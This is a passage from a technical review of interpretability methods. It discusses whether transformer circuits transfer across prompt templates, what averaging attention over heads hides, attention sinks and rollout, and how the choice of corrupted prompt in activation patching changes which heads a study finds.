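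The mixed circuits scored at least 46% on both of their tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair, which covered three models. With basic EAP, a cruder estimator, two of nine combinations did not follow this pattern. In one of them, the mixed circuit did well on addition but scored only 8% on the other task. A faithfulness score can therefore miss mixing, though this does not happen every time.

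### The IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names

The same thing could happen within one task if the model handles the task's templates in different ways. Nainani and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed discards any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani and colleagues wrote 200 prompts that repeat both names by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before John hands over the drink. They wrote 200 more in which "Mary" appears a third time.

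| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did worse on these sentences but usually still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, even though it should have failed.

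Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits and called it S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject (here "John"). The original prompts repeat only "John", so the circuit contains a path to the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but none from a second "Mary". The new prompts repeat both names, but ablating everything outside the circuit removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated. The downstream heads then receive a signal only about "John" and steer the name movers away from that name, so the circuit outputs "Mary". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

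Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths so that the circuit would describe what the model does. Adding ten edges from the second "Mary" to the circuit's original 110 lowered its logit difference to 1.62, or 77% of the full model's. For prompts with three mentions of the name, they added 20 edges and reached a similar score. When they repeated the path patching on the new prompts, the same heads had the largest effects. Both new circuits use all 26 original heads.

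This is good but limited evidence that the heads carry over to the new prompts. The search started from the original circuit and added to it, which favours reuse of the same heads, and the 23% that the new circuit leaves unexplained could involve other heads. The new prompts also keep the original opening and ending, so they differ only slightly from the original templates.

Later work with automated methods found broadly similar results. Rai and colleagues tested a similar variant, in which "Mary was talking on the phone" comes between the two original clauses. When they patched every edge in GPT-2 small directly, the circuit from ordinary IOI prompts scored 95% on this variant, and the variant's own circuit scored 92%. The variant's circuit transferred equally well to ordinary IOI prompts.

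### Templates that use different edges

Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts from many templates. They used CEAP, their lower-noise scoring method, to find a separate circuit for each prompt, then compared every pair of circuits. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and their circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

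The templates' design suggests a possible reason for the split. In "The [plural noun] that the [singular noun]", the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the last word, so no head has to bring the relevant grammatical number from an earlier position. In "The [singular noun] from the [plural noun]", they differ in the second word, so heads have to carry that information forward past a distracting noun. People would call both agreement, but the model has to do something different in each. This is only a guess about which templates fall into which group.

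Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their own agreement result weakens this argument, because the circuits form only two main groups even though the list of templates is long. If the number of groups stays small, a varied sample of templates can cover them. A study with two randomly chosen templates has a 49% chance of missing a group that contains 30% of all templates. With ten templates, the chance falls to 3%, though most studies would still miss a rare group.

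Using a narrow set of prompt templates can have serious consequences for anyone who relies on the resulting circuit to change a model's behaviour. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit they had found on one prompt to patch another. They were trying to encourage plural verbs, but the model moved towards singular verbs.

Another experiment tested whether models with very few nonzero connections would use one circuit for all templates. Greater sparsity increased the overlap between circuits for different templates, but it increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks by a comparable amount. The circuits may have overlapped more simply because the sparse models had fewer parts to use.

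### How much transfers between variants of a task

Edge overlap doesn't show whether two circuits do the same job, so Rai and colleagues also ran transfer tests, which check whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. They built 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. Each pair of variants they compared differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the word order, or the use of "Person X" in place of a name. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

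The average overlap between circuits for variants of a task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Much of the apparent difference between variants may be estimation noise, because two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, and five of the 21 averages are above that. However, using half the data makes each circuit noisier, so the overlap between two full-sized samples of one variant is probably higher than 0.58. The lowest average, 0.30, is harder to explain as noise. It comes from replacing names with letters in GPT-2 small.

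Across the 136 pairs of variants tested, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one case of one-way transfer, in Llama, the circuit from sentences about three people scored 98% on sentences about two, while the two-person circuit scored 90% on those sentences and only 57% on sentences about three. The harder prompts may need everything the easier ones need and more, in which case researchers who use only the easiest version of a task will miss part of the computation. This could explain many of the one-way transfers, so Rai and colleagues treat only the seven failures in both directions as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

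The largest shortfall among those seven pairs is for entity binding in Qwen. Each prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, as in "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and ends with a question about what one box contains. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found using eighth-box prompts scored 93%, and the circuit found using third-box prompts scored 39%. Both circuits were scored on the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain the gap.

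Rai and colleagues calculated a noise floor to see how large a gap chance could produce. They redrew each set of 200 test prompts twice, compared the same circuit's two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that 95% of the comparisons did not exceed. For this pair it is 5.8 percentage points, far below the observed gap of 54 points.

However, the floor is too low because it is calculated by varying only the test prompts while keeping the circuits fixed. Using a new sample of prompts to find the circuits would change them too, as the bootstrap results of Méloux and colleagues showed. This added variation is unlikely to account for a shortfall of 54 points, but it could account for the smallest shortfalls among the seven pairs, which are 6 to 8 points against floors of about 5 or 6.

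Another doubt is whether the reverse transfer in the same example failed. The eighth-box circuit scored 96% on third-box questions, which Rai and colleagues count as a failure because the third-box circuit scored 108%. But a perfect match with the full model would score 100%, so the transferred circuit was closer to the model than the circuit made for those prompts. Judged by closeness to the full model, the eighth-box circuit transfers and this pair belongs with the one-way cases. The other six pairs still fail in both directions.

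Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts before finding circuits. Their method scores every edge for every prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit per cluster. Across the seven pairs of prompt variants, between 87% and 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four pairs, each cluster's circuit also worked clearly better on its own variant. Random groups produced a similarly clear split in two pairs.

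Researchers can use this clustering method to find variation they had not thought to label, but they need to set the number of clusters. Rai and colleagues did so because the method otherwise typically produced about ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. On pairs with some transfer, its clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

### Components that recur in every task

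The evidence so far seems to conflict, since Nainani and colleagues found the same heads on new sentences while Wu and colleagues found almost entirely different edges. The unit of analysis probably explains part of this difference. A model can use the same heads on two templates but connect them differently, in which case the heads will look far more stable than the edges.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the choice of unit matters. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used EAP-IG to score every attention head and MLP, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit was the set of components in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then repeated the analysis using individual neurons inside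 the MLPs as the units.

| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. For example, removing the addition circuit typically hurt another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were task-specific, but very few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

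Much of the consistency comes from components that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Of these, 14 were whole MLPs and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Relevance patching, another scoring method, gave a less extreme result, with a median of 78.4% and a gap of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs. The choice of method also had a large effect. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

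The consensus rule can also leave out components that only a less common template needs. If 60% of prompts need head A and 40% need head B, only A appears in at least half of the prompt circuits, so the task circuit leaves out B. A stricter rule leaves out more. When Li and Subramani required a component to appear in every prompt's circuit, the average share fell to 38.5%.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as a model's use of a consistent circuit across different inputs, and presents three case studies that link stability, or the lack of it, to how well a model generalises. On this view, a circuit that changes between templates is a possible sign that the model has learned separate tricks and may fail on new wordings.

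Li and Subramani followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training and found that the reuse of components across prompts was highest near the beginning and then declined. The model's accuracy was close to chance for most of training. High reuse therefore does not by itself mean that a model has learned a general solution, and a researcher should check accuracy before interpreting reuse.

### Confounds inside a prompt pair

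Varying the templates does not help if every pair of clean and corrupted prompts contains the same unintended difference, such as a difference in token count. Patching usually copies an activation to the same position in the other run. If the clean prompt contains "Mary and John" and the corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with a name that takes two tokens, every later word shifts by one position, and the clean activation for "John" is copied to the position of "and". Rai and colleagues avoided this by matching the token length of the two prompts in each pair.

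Names that fit into one token tend to be common, so a study that uses only these names provides little evidence about rare ones. Tokenization also limits which numbers a study can use. Rai and colleagues tested addition only in Llama, partly because GPT-2 and Qwen split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

Word frequency can also mislead, because a model may give a common name a higher logit than a rare one in almost any sentence. If the right answer is usually the more common name, a head that favours common words will seem to identify the indirect object. Using each pair of names twice, with the roles exchanged, removes the common name's advantage from the average. Common and rare words are still not interchangeable, since their circuits can differ in structure even where they function similarly.

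Name order matters even when the words are identical. If the correct name always comes first, a researcher can't distinguish a head that finds the indirect object from one that copies the first name. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit derived from prompts with the correct name first scored 52% on prompts with it second, while the circuit derived from those prompts scored 85%. On prompts with the correct name first, the circuit from the opposite order scored 55% and the native circuit scored 59%. In Qwen, the circuit from prompts with the correct name first scored only 4 points below the native circuit on the reverse order.

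Nainani and colleagues found a possible source of such an effect in their sentences that repeat both names. GPT-2 small did better when the correct name came first, and head 2.2 attended much more strongly to the position after whichever name appeared first. The overall logit difference was roughly the average of the results for the two orders, so researchers should report the result for each order as well as balance them.

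### What "the circuit for the task" can mean

The work of Nainani and colleagues supports the claim that the 26 heads in GPT-2 small take part in IOI on more than the original sentences. It does not support treating the original account of the algorithm, or the original list of edges, as complete. A circuit that outperforms the model on new prompts also fails to explain the model.

Given Wu and colleagues' result, researchers who claim to have found a circuit should name the templates they used. Wu and colleagues suggest going further and defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. "This is the circuit for the task" would then be true by definition, but researchers would still have to work out which prompts belong to the task, and they could not do that from one template.

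The transfer tests of Rai and colleagues set a more practical standard. A circuit can be named after a task to the extent that it works on variants of the task that were not used to find it. A failure to transfer in one direction may only mean that the original prompts were too easy. Li and Subramani also require that the circuit matter more for this task than for others. Testing more templates cannot establish this, because a set of heads and MLPs may pass every test of wording and still be used by the model for almost every task.

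## What is lost when attention is averaged over heads

GPT-2 small produces 144 attention maps for every prompt, one per head. Researchers often average the maps within a layer or across the whole model to make them easier to read, then report which tokens receive the most attention. The average hides differences between heads, as averaging over templates does for differences between templates. It also leaves out each head's value and output weights.

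### Why the mean cannot reproduce a layer's output

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for a layer with several heads. The model places the heads' results side by side and multiplies them by one output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the formula into a sum. Leaving out bias terms, the attention part of a layer adds this to the residual stream at position t:

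output(t) = Σ_h Σ_j A_h(t, j) · x(j) W_h

A_h(t, j) is the weight that head h at position t gives to position j, x(j) is the layer's input at position j, and W_h is the head's value matrix multiplied by its block of the output matrix. The layer multiplies each head's attention-weighted inputs by that head's own W_h before summing over heads.

To see what the mean attention matrix preserves, write each head's attention and weights as the mean over heads plus a deviation. For H heads, with Ā and W̄ for the means,

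output = H · Ā x W̄ + remainder

remainder = Σ_h (A_h − Ā) x (W_h − W̄)

The remainder depends on which head attends where, and Ā does not contain that information. It is zero if all heads have the same W_h or the same attention pattern. Otherwise it is zero only when the deviations happen to cancel. Two layers with the same mean attention can therefore produce different outputs, even if each W_h is the same in both layers.

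To calculate a head's direct effect on the logit difference, we can replace W_h with one number per token, which is how much the logit difference rises per unit of the head's attention to that token. The examples that follow use invented numbers of this kind.

### Three ways the mean misleads

If one head of twelve puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" and each of the other eleven puts 0.02 there, the mean is (0.9 + 11 × 0.02) / 12 = 0.093. A layer with no specialised head, in which every head put 0.093 on "Mary", would have the same mean. The sentence about John and Mary has 14 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put 0.071 on each. "Mary" therefore barely stands out in the mean map, even though one head attends almost entirely to it.

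In real models, a few heads can carry much of a signal. *RECAP* (2026) examined a "revisit" signal, which concerns attention that returns to the image, in three vision-language models (models that take both images and text). In each model, the ten strongest heads carried at least 53% of the signal but made up at most 4% of all heads.

Mean attention can also stay the same while the behaviour reverses. In the next example, head A copies whichever name it attends to, adding 4 to that name's logit per unit of attention. Head B adds nothing to any name's logit. The two heads swap attention targets between the clean and corrupted prompts.

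| | Head A on "Mary" / "John" | Head B on "Mary" / "John" | Mean | Effect on "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.45 / 0.45 | +2.8 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.45 / 0.45 | −2.8 |

The logit difference changes by 5.6 between the two prompts, but the mean attention map stays the same. Adding ten more heads that attend the same way on both prompts would not change this. A researcher who compared only mean maps would conclude that attention is unrelated to the difference between the prompts.

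Averaging could also mislead in the IOI circuit, because its name movers and negative name movers attend to the same name but have opposite effects on its logit. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" per unit of attention and a negative name mover subtracts 2. If both put 0.6 on "Mary", their combined effect is 1.8 − 1.2 = +0.6. If the name mover puts 0.9 there and the negative name mover 0.3, the effect is +2.1. If those weights are swapped, it is −0.9. The mean attention to "Mary" is 0.6 in all three cases. Even an increase in mean attention to the correct name need not raise its logit, because the effect depends on which head the increase comes from.

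### How averaging spreads attention out

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is −Σ p log p over the attention weights p, which is zero when all the attention falls on one token and largest when every token gets the same share. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-Aware Core-Set Selection*, prove that

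entropy of the mean ≥ mean of the heads' entropies ≥ lowest entropy of any head

The left-hand inequality is strict unless all the heads have identical attention. The proof needs only the concavity of entropy and weights that are non-negative and sum to one, as every attention head's are. Zhan and colleagues state the theorem for heads that attend to non-overlapping sets of tokens, but they need that assumption only for a separate claim, that the mean covers more tokens than any single head does. They apply the theorem to brain scans, with brain regions in place of tokens, but the inequality also holds for text.

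If head A attends only to "Mary" and head B only to "John", each has an entropy of zero, but their mean puts half on each name and has an entropy of 1 bit. The increase is smaller when the heads overlap. If A puts 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John" (0.47 bits) and B puts 0.5 on each (1 bit), their entropies average 0.73 bits, while the mean map, with 0.7 and 0.3, has 0.88 bits. A mean map can therefore be less spread out than one of its heads, as it is here with B. For H heads, the mean map's entropy exceeds the heads' average entropy by at most log₂ H, or 3.6 bits for twelve heads, and reaches that limit only when no two heads attend to the same token.

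Averaging can blur together heads that each attend sharply to different tokens, so a diffuse mean map is poor evidence that the individual heads are diffuse. If a name mover and a negative name mover have the same sharp attention pattern, their mean is also sharp, but it does not show that the two heads have opposite effects.

### Attention sinks

Much of the attention in a language model goes to tokens that seem to contribute little. *Surgery* (2026) defines an attention sink as disproportionately high attention to specific positions, most often the first token. The strength of the sink varies greatly between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, it is strong in the first head of layer 32 and weak in the first head of layer 1.

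A head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its attention somewhere. The first token is a convenient place. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to it, while it can receive nothing from any other token. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), its value vector is also close to zero. If it is exactly zero, a head's output is

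output = (1 − weight on the first token) × mix of the other tokens

with the other tokens' weights rescaled to sum to one. The weight on the first token then works like a volume control: at 0.95, the head is almost silent.

Heads that attend mostly to the first token can dominate an average. Suppose ten of twelve heads put 0.8 on the first token and spread the rest evenly over the other 13, while two heads put 0.1 on the first token and 0.8 on "Mary". The mean is 0.68 on the first token and about 0.15 on "Mary". About two thirds of the averaged attention is then on the first token, where it adds almost nothing to the output.

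Researchers often drop attention to the first token, which acts as a sink, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If they rescale each head before averaging, a head with 0.95 of its attention on the sink has its remaining weights multiplied by 20, so it counts as much in the average as a head that attends mostly to other tokens. If they average first and then rescale, heads that attend mostly to the sink contribute little.

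Researchers still disagree about whether the sink carries information that the model uses. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating the heads with the highest first-token scores consistently had minimal impact, which is consistent with the idea that these heads are inactive. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites both work that treats the sink as an implicit "no-op" and a recent analysis arguing that it carries structured, global information that shapes the output. Researchers who remove the first token from an attention map should probably patch that token to check that the behaviour under study doesn't depend on it.

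### What attention rollout does with the average

An attention map of one layer shows which positions its heads read from, but by the middle of the network each position already holds a mixture of information from earlier tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which is meant to trace attention back to the input. At each layer, rollout averages the attention matrix over heads and mixes it in equal parts with the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream carrying each token forward unchanged. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers. An input token's score is the total weight of all paths from it to the final position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

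Rollout multiplies head averages, so it gives every pairing of heads in two successive layers the same weight, whether or not the later head uses the earlier one's output. With twelve heads per layer, each of the 144 pairings gets a weight of 1/144. Rollout also tracks only the information that heads move, so it does not represent the influence of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which act by changing the queries of the name mover heads.

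Attention sinks make the problem worse. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared rollout maps of different texts. The maps looked much the same for every text, with nearly all the attention on a few unimportant tokens.

Weight probably builds up on the first token because, in a left-to-right model, that token can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it stays there. If every other token puts half its attention on the first, 50% of the weight is there after one attention step, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. A 12-layer model has 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of attention steps and residual steps, and 93% of these include four or more attention steps.

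Liang and colleagues separated the paths by number of attention steps. The one-step map, which is the average over all heads and layers, showed the weakest sinks. They then trained an image classifier on maps from some models to recognise which text had produced each map, and tested it on maps from a model not used in training.

| Map, tested on Qwen2-1.5b | Texts identified correctly |
|---|---|
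| Full rollout | 27.9% |
| One attention step | 52.6% |
| Two steps | 67.1% |
| Three steps | 76.5% |

Full rollout loses information that shorter paths preserve. Sinks can't fully explain the loss, because on this model the three-step maps did better than the one-step maps despite having stronger sinks. The result also counts in favour of averaging, because all these maps start from head averages and still differ enough between texts, and agree enough between models, for the classifier to match them.

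### When an average is useful

Abnar and Zuidema are cautious about analyzing single heads because the MLP after each attention step mixes the heads' outputs. The next layer receives one combined state at each position, with no labels showing which head contributed which part. An analysis that follows one head across layers has to account for this mixing. This is a fair argument for treating the layer as the unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that an unweighted mean over heads describes the layer well. Abnar and Zuidema say they averaged over heads "for simplicity".

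Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model with eight heads per layer to choose singular or plural verbs. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker and recording the change in the model's answer. At the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for plain averaged attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, where they compared the maps with gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Both models could attend in either direction, but Abnar and Zuidema warn that in left-to-right models rollout will favour early tokens unless researchers correct for how many positions can attend to each one.

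An average over heads can also serve as a coarse screen for strong attention to a token, because no head's attention to the token can exceed the mean times the number of heads. If the mean over the twelve heads in a layer is 0.005, no head in that layer puts more than 0.06 on the token, which rules out strong attention to it there. If the same mean is taken over all 144 heads, one head could put 0.72 on the token. The screen works only for attention on a single prompt. An unchanged mean between two prompts does not rule out changes in individual heads, as the exchange of targets between heads A and B showed.

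*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) averages attention over heads to get one value per token of a document, which also allows comparison between models whose heads do not correspond.

Engineering results are mixed on how much averaging over heads hurts performance. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) used attention to choose which layers should guide a model's answers. Averaging over all heads worked best for Gemma-7B, the first half of the heads worked best for LLaMA-7B, and the choice made no difference for Mistral-7B. A single head scored 38.4% on a truthfulness test, compared with 36.8% for the average, but it was one of three chosen for disagreeing most with the average, so some of its lead may be luck.

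Other comparisons favour selection or weighting:

- *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) used attention maps as a training signal, and maps from specialised groups of heads beat averages over all heads by 2.6 points in the best case.
- *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) gave more weight to heads with concentrated attention and gained 2.3 to 4.7 points over a plain average on five classification tasks. Concentration is a risky guide in a language model, where a head fixed on the first token is very concentrated.
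- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removed random parts of the input, measured the effect on the model's text, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict it. The weighted maps were about as reliable as fresh ablations for every example, in settings where a plain average over layers and heads was "quite inaccurate".

The last of these is the most relevant to circuit studies because it checks attention against the effects of changing the input. Better scores in the other two show that averaging discards usable information, but not that the remaining heads explain anything.

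### Alternatives to a plain mean

Researchers can avoid this loss by looking at each head's map separately, which requires no extra model runs. Inspecting 144 heads is slow, so many researchers first select some. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) did this because an average over all heads would mix attention to the letters it was studying with attention that served other functions. It kept the same heads in every bootstrap resample, so its error bars leave out the uncertainty about which heads to select. Repeating the selection in each resample would include that uncertainty.

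Taking the maximum over heads preserves the 0.9 weight of the single head, which averaging would dilute. However, the maximum doesn't show when heads exchange targets, because the largest weight on "Mary" is 0.8 on both prompts. It also tends to rise with the number of heads, and on the first token it will usually be close to one.

Gradient-weighted averages give more weight to heads whose attention affects the output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a broad survey, describes the aim as finding which attended tokens influence the result. An influential 2021 version by Chefer and colleagues multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and drops negative products before averaging. Dropping them would remove much of the negative name movers' effect from the average.

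*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) applies the idea to rollout. It computes the gradient of the predicted class with respect to the attention layers and weights each head by the sum of its absolute or squared gradients. The method was tested on one image classifier by showing the model only the regions that each map highlighted. Confidence dropped by 25.8% on average with plain rollout and by 22.1% with the squared version of GMAR. It rose for 46.2% of images with rollout, 55.9% with GMAR and 65.8% with Grad-CAM, an older gradient method. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences may not be real. Absolute and squared gradients discard the sign, so a head that works against the answer can get as much weight as one that supports it.

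Value-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head would write from that token. This removes most of the attention sink, because the sink token's value vector is near zero. Size doesn't distinguish a name mover from a negative name mover, but the sign of the vector's projection onto the difference between the output directions for "Mary" and "John" does. This projection measures only a head's direct effect, so heads that work through later heads can still score near zero.

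Patching one head at a time measures its direct and indirect effects together. It needs a separate run for each head, while a single run produces all the attention maps. The table shows the results of applying each method to the three invented examples.

| Method | Finds the one strong head | Detects exchanged targets | Separates opposite outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over heads | barely | no | no |
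| Maximum over heads | yes | no | no |
| Separate map for each head | yes | yes | no |
| Average weighted by gradient size | if its gradient is large | yes | no |
| Value-weighted map for each head | yes | yes | only with the sign |
| Patching each head | yes | yes | yes |

### Why a separate map for each head is not enough

Even researchers who carefully analyze each head can mistake where a head attends for what it does. Kadem and Zheng recount that Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. Three studies from 2026 test how well evidence about single heads indicates their role in current models.

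Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave 17 models a pattern-completion task, such as continuing AAABAAA with B. They scored each head on how closely the structure of its outputs matched that of brain recordings from people who had done a similar task with icons. They also used patching to estimate how much each head contributed to the right answer. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.017. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score. Compared with removing random heads, accuracy fell by up to 42.6 percentage points more when they removed the heads with the highest patching scores, and by up to 12.8 points more when they removed the most brain-like ones.

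"Novelty heads" favour the symbol that occurs only once, and in all 17 models their attention followed where people looked. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 of these heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%. Removing the 800 heads with the highest patching scores reduced it to zero.

About 47% of all heads fitted the novelty profile, while 18% fitted a profile that favours repeated symbols. An average over heads would therefore probably resemble the novelty profile and reflect heads that the task hardly needs. However, in five of the eight patterns the symbol that occurs once is also the answer, so these heads may be attending to the answer rather than to novelty. The evidence that the task hardly needs them is also uncertain, because other heads may have compensated for those removed, and the random heads used for comparison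 did not come from the same layers.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied the common practice of ranking heads in vision-language models by their attention to the relevant part of an image. They varied the question, the image collection and the positions whose attention they averaged: the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 100 heads from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 in common. A median of 84 heads stayed in the top 100 when the image collection changed, compared with 55 when the type of question changed and only 49 when the positions changed.

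They then tested whether the model needed each set of 100 heads by blocking the heads' attention to the image and measuring how far the right answer's probability fell. When they blocked attention from the question tokens, the fall was about 0.12 for the two sets found with direct questions, such as "Find the truck". It was close to zero for 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and for the 100 heads that attended most to the image. How much a head attended to the image was therefore a poor guide to whether the model needed it, but the positions the attention came from mattered a great deal.

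Steering, another popular test, gave a different result. Researchers force heads to attend to one region and check whether the model's answer follows. None of the twelve sets steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. Scores for single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a study with only one random control could reach almost any conclusion. *Gaze Heads* (2026) used only one, a set of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35. Kadir and Sonntag used the same very strong intervention as *Gaze Heads*. A pilot with weaker steering suggested that some of the selected sets may then steer better than random heads.

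Their necessity test shows that a model needs certain heads, which is still less than showing what the heads compute. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, pursued that further question in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, comparisons and calculations with times. Quirke looked for heads that met four conditions:

- Removing them damages the task.
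- A simple classifier can read task information from their activations.
- Restoring their activations in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Moving their activations into another prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's computation.

On time calculations in Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest loss on any other type of task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this is convincing evidence that the leading head is a "time calculation" head.

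Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The patch had moved something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

In Quirke's main comparison, the damage was repairable in this way for eight heads and head sets, but none of them transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the test itself may partly explain the failures. Adding a known task signal to a prompt that did not specify a task raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, which is closer to the situation in the head tests. Quirke therefore does not claim that transferable heads don't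 exist. Some of the five-head sets also combined heads the model needed while reading the prompt with heads it needed while answering, so patching a whole set can hide differences between heads, just as averaging does.

### Averages over layers, positions and prompts

The algebra of averaging over heads also applies to averages over other items that do different things. Layers perform different steps of a computation, so an average over layers can combine the detection of a repeated name in earlier layers with the copying of a different name in later ones.

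Averaging over positions lowers the measured attention of heads that work at only one position, such as the name movers in the IOI circuit. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" from the last token and none from the other 13 tokens, its average attention to "Mary" is 0.064.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a head's preference if the prompts are not aligned by role. Suppose a head always puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name and 0.1 on the wrong one, and the right name comes first in half the prompts. Averaging by position gives 0.45 for both the first name and the second, so the head appears to have no preference. Aligning the prompts by role before averaging, with the right names in one column and the wrong names in another, recovers the 0.8 and the 0.1.

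## How the corrupted prompt, the ablation and the metric shape the result

Patching one head at a time avoids the information loss from averaging, but the measured effect depends on which activation the researcher chooses to replace the head's own. The same head on the same clean prompt can have a large effect with one corrupted prompt and none with another.

### Swapped names and new names

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which part of the IOI circuit a study finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) copied each head's clean activation into the corrupted run and averaged the effect over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They corrupted "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" in two ways. One changes the second "John"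 to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The other replaces the first two names with unrelated ones and keeps the last, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Corruption | Heads that help the answer | Heads that work against it |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names become new names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

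With the swap, the list of helpful heads includes three of the four S-inhibition heads and an induction head, but only one of the three name movers. With the new names, it includes all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. The two lists share only head 9.9, a Jaccard overlap of 1/7, or 0.14.

The circuit's mechanism explains most of this. An S-inhibition head mainly steers the name movers away from one position. In the sentence about Alice and Bob, steering them away from the first position makes them copy "Bob", which does not make "Mary" more likely. Only a head that writes the names themselves can restore the answer. After the swap, "John" and "Mary" are both still in the sentence, so restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once.

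Wang and colleagues corrupt the prompt by using three new names, which removes both kinds of information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component tracks, and wide ones for confirming a whole circuit.

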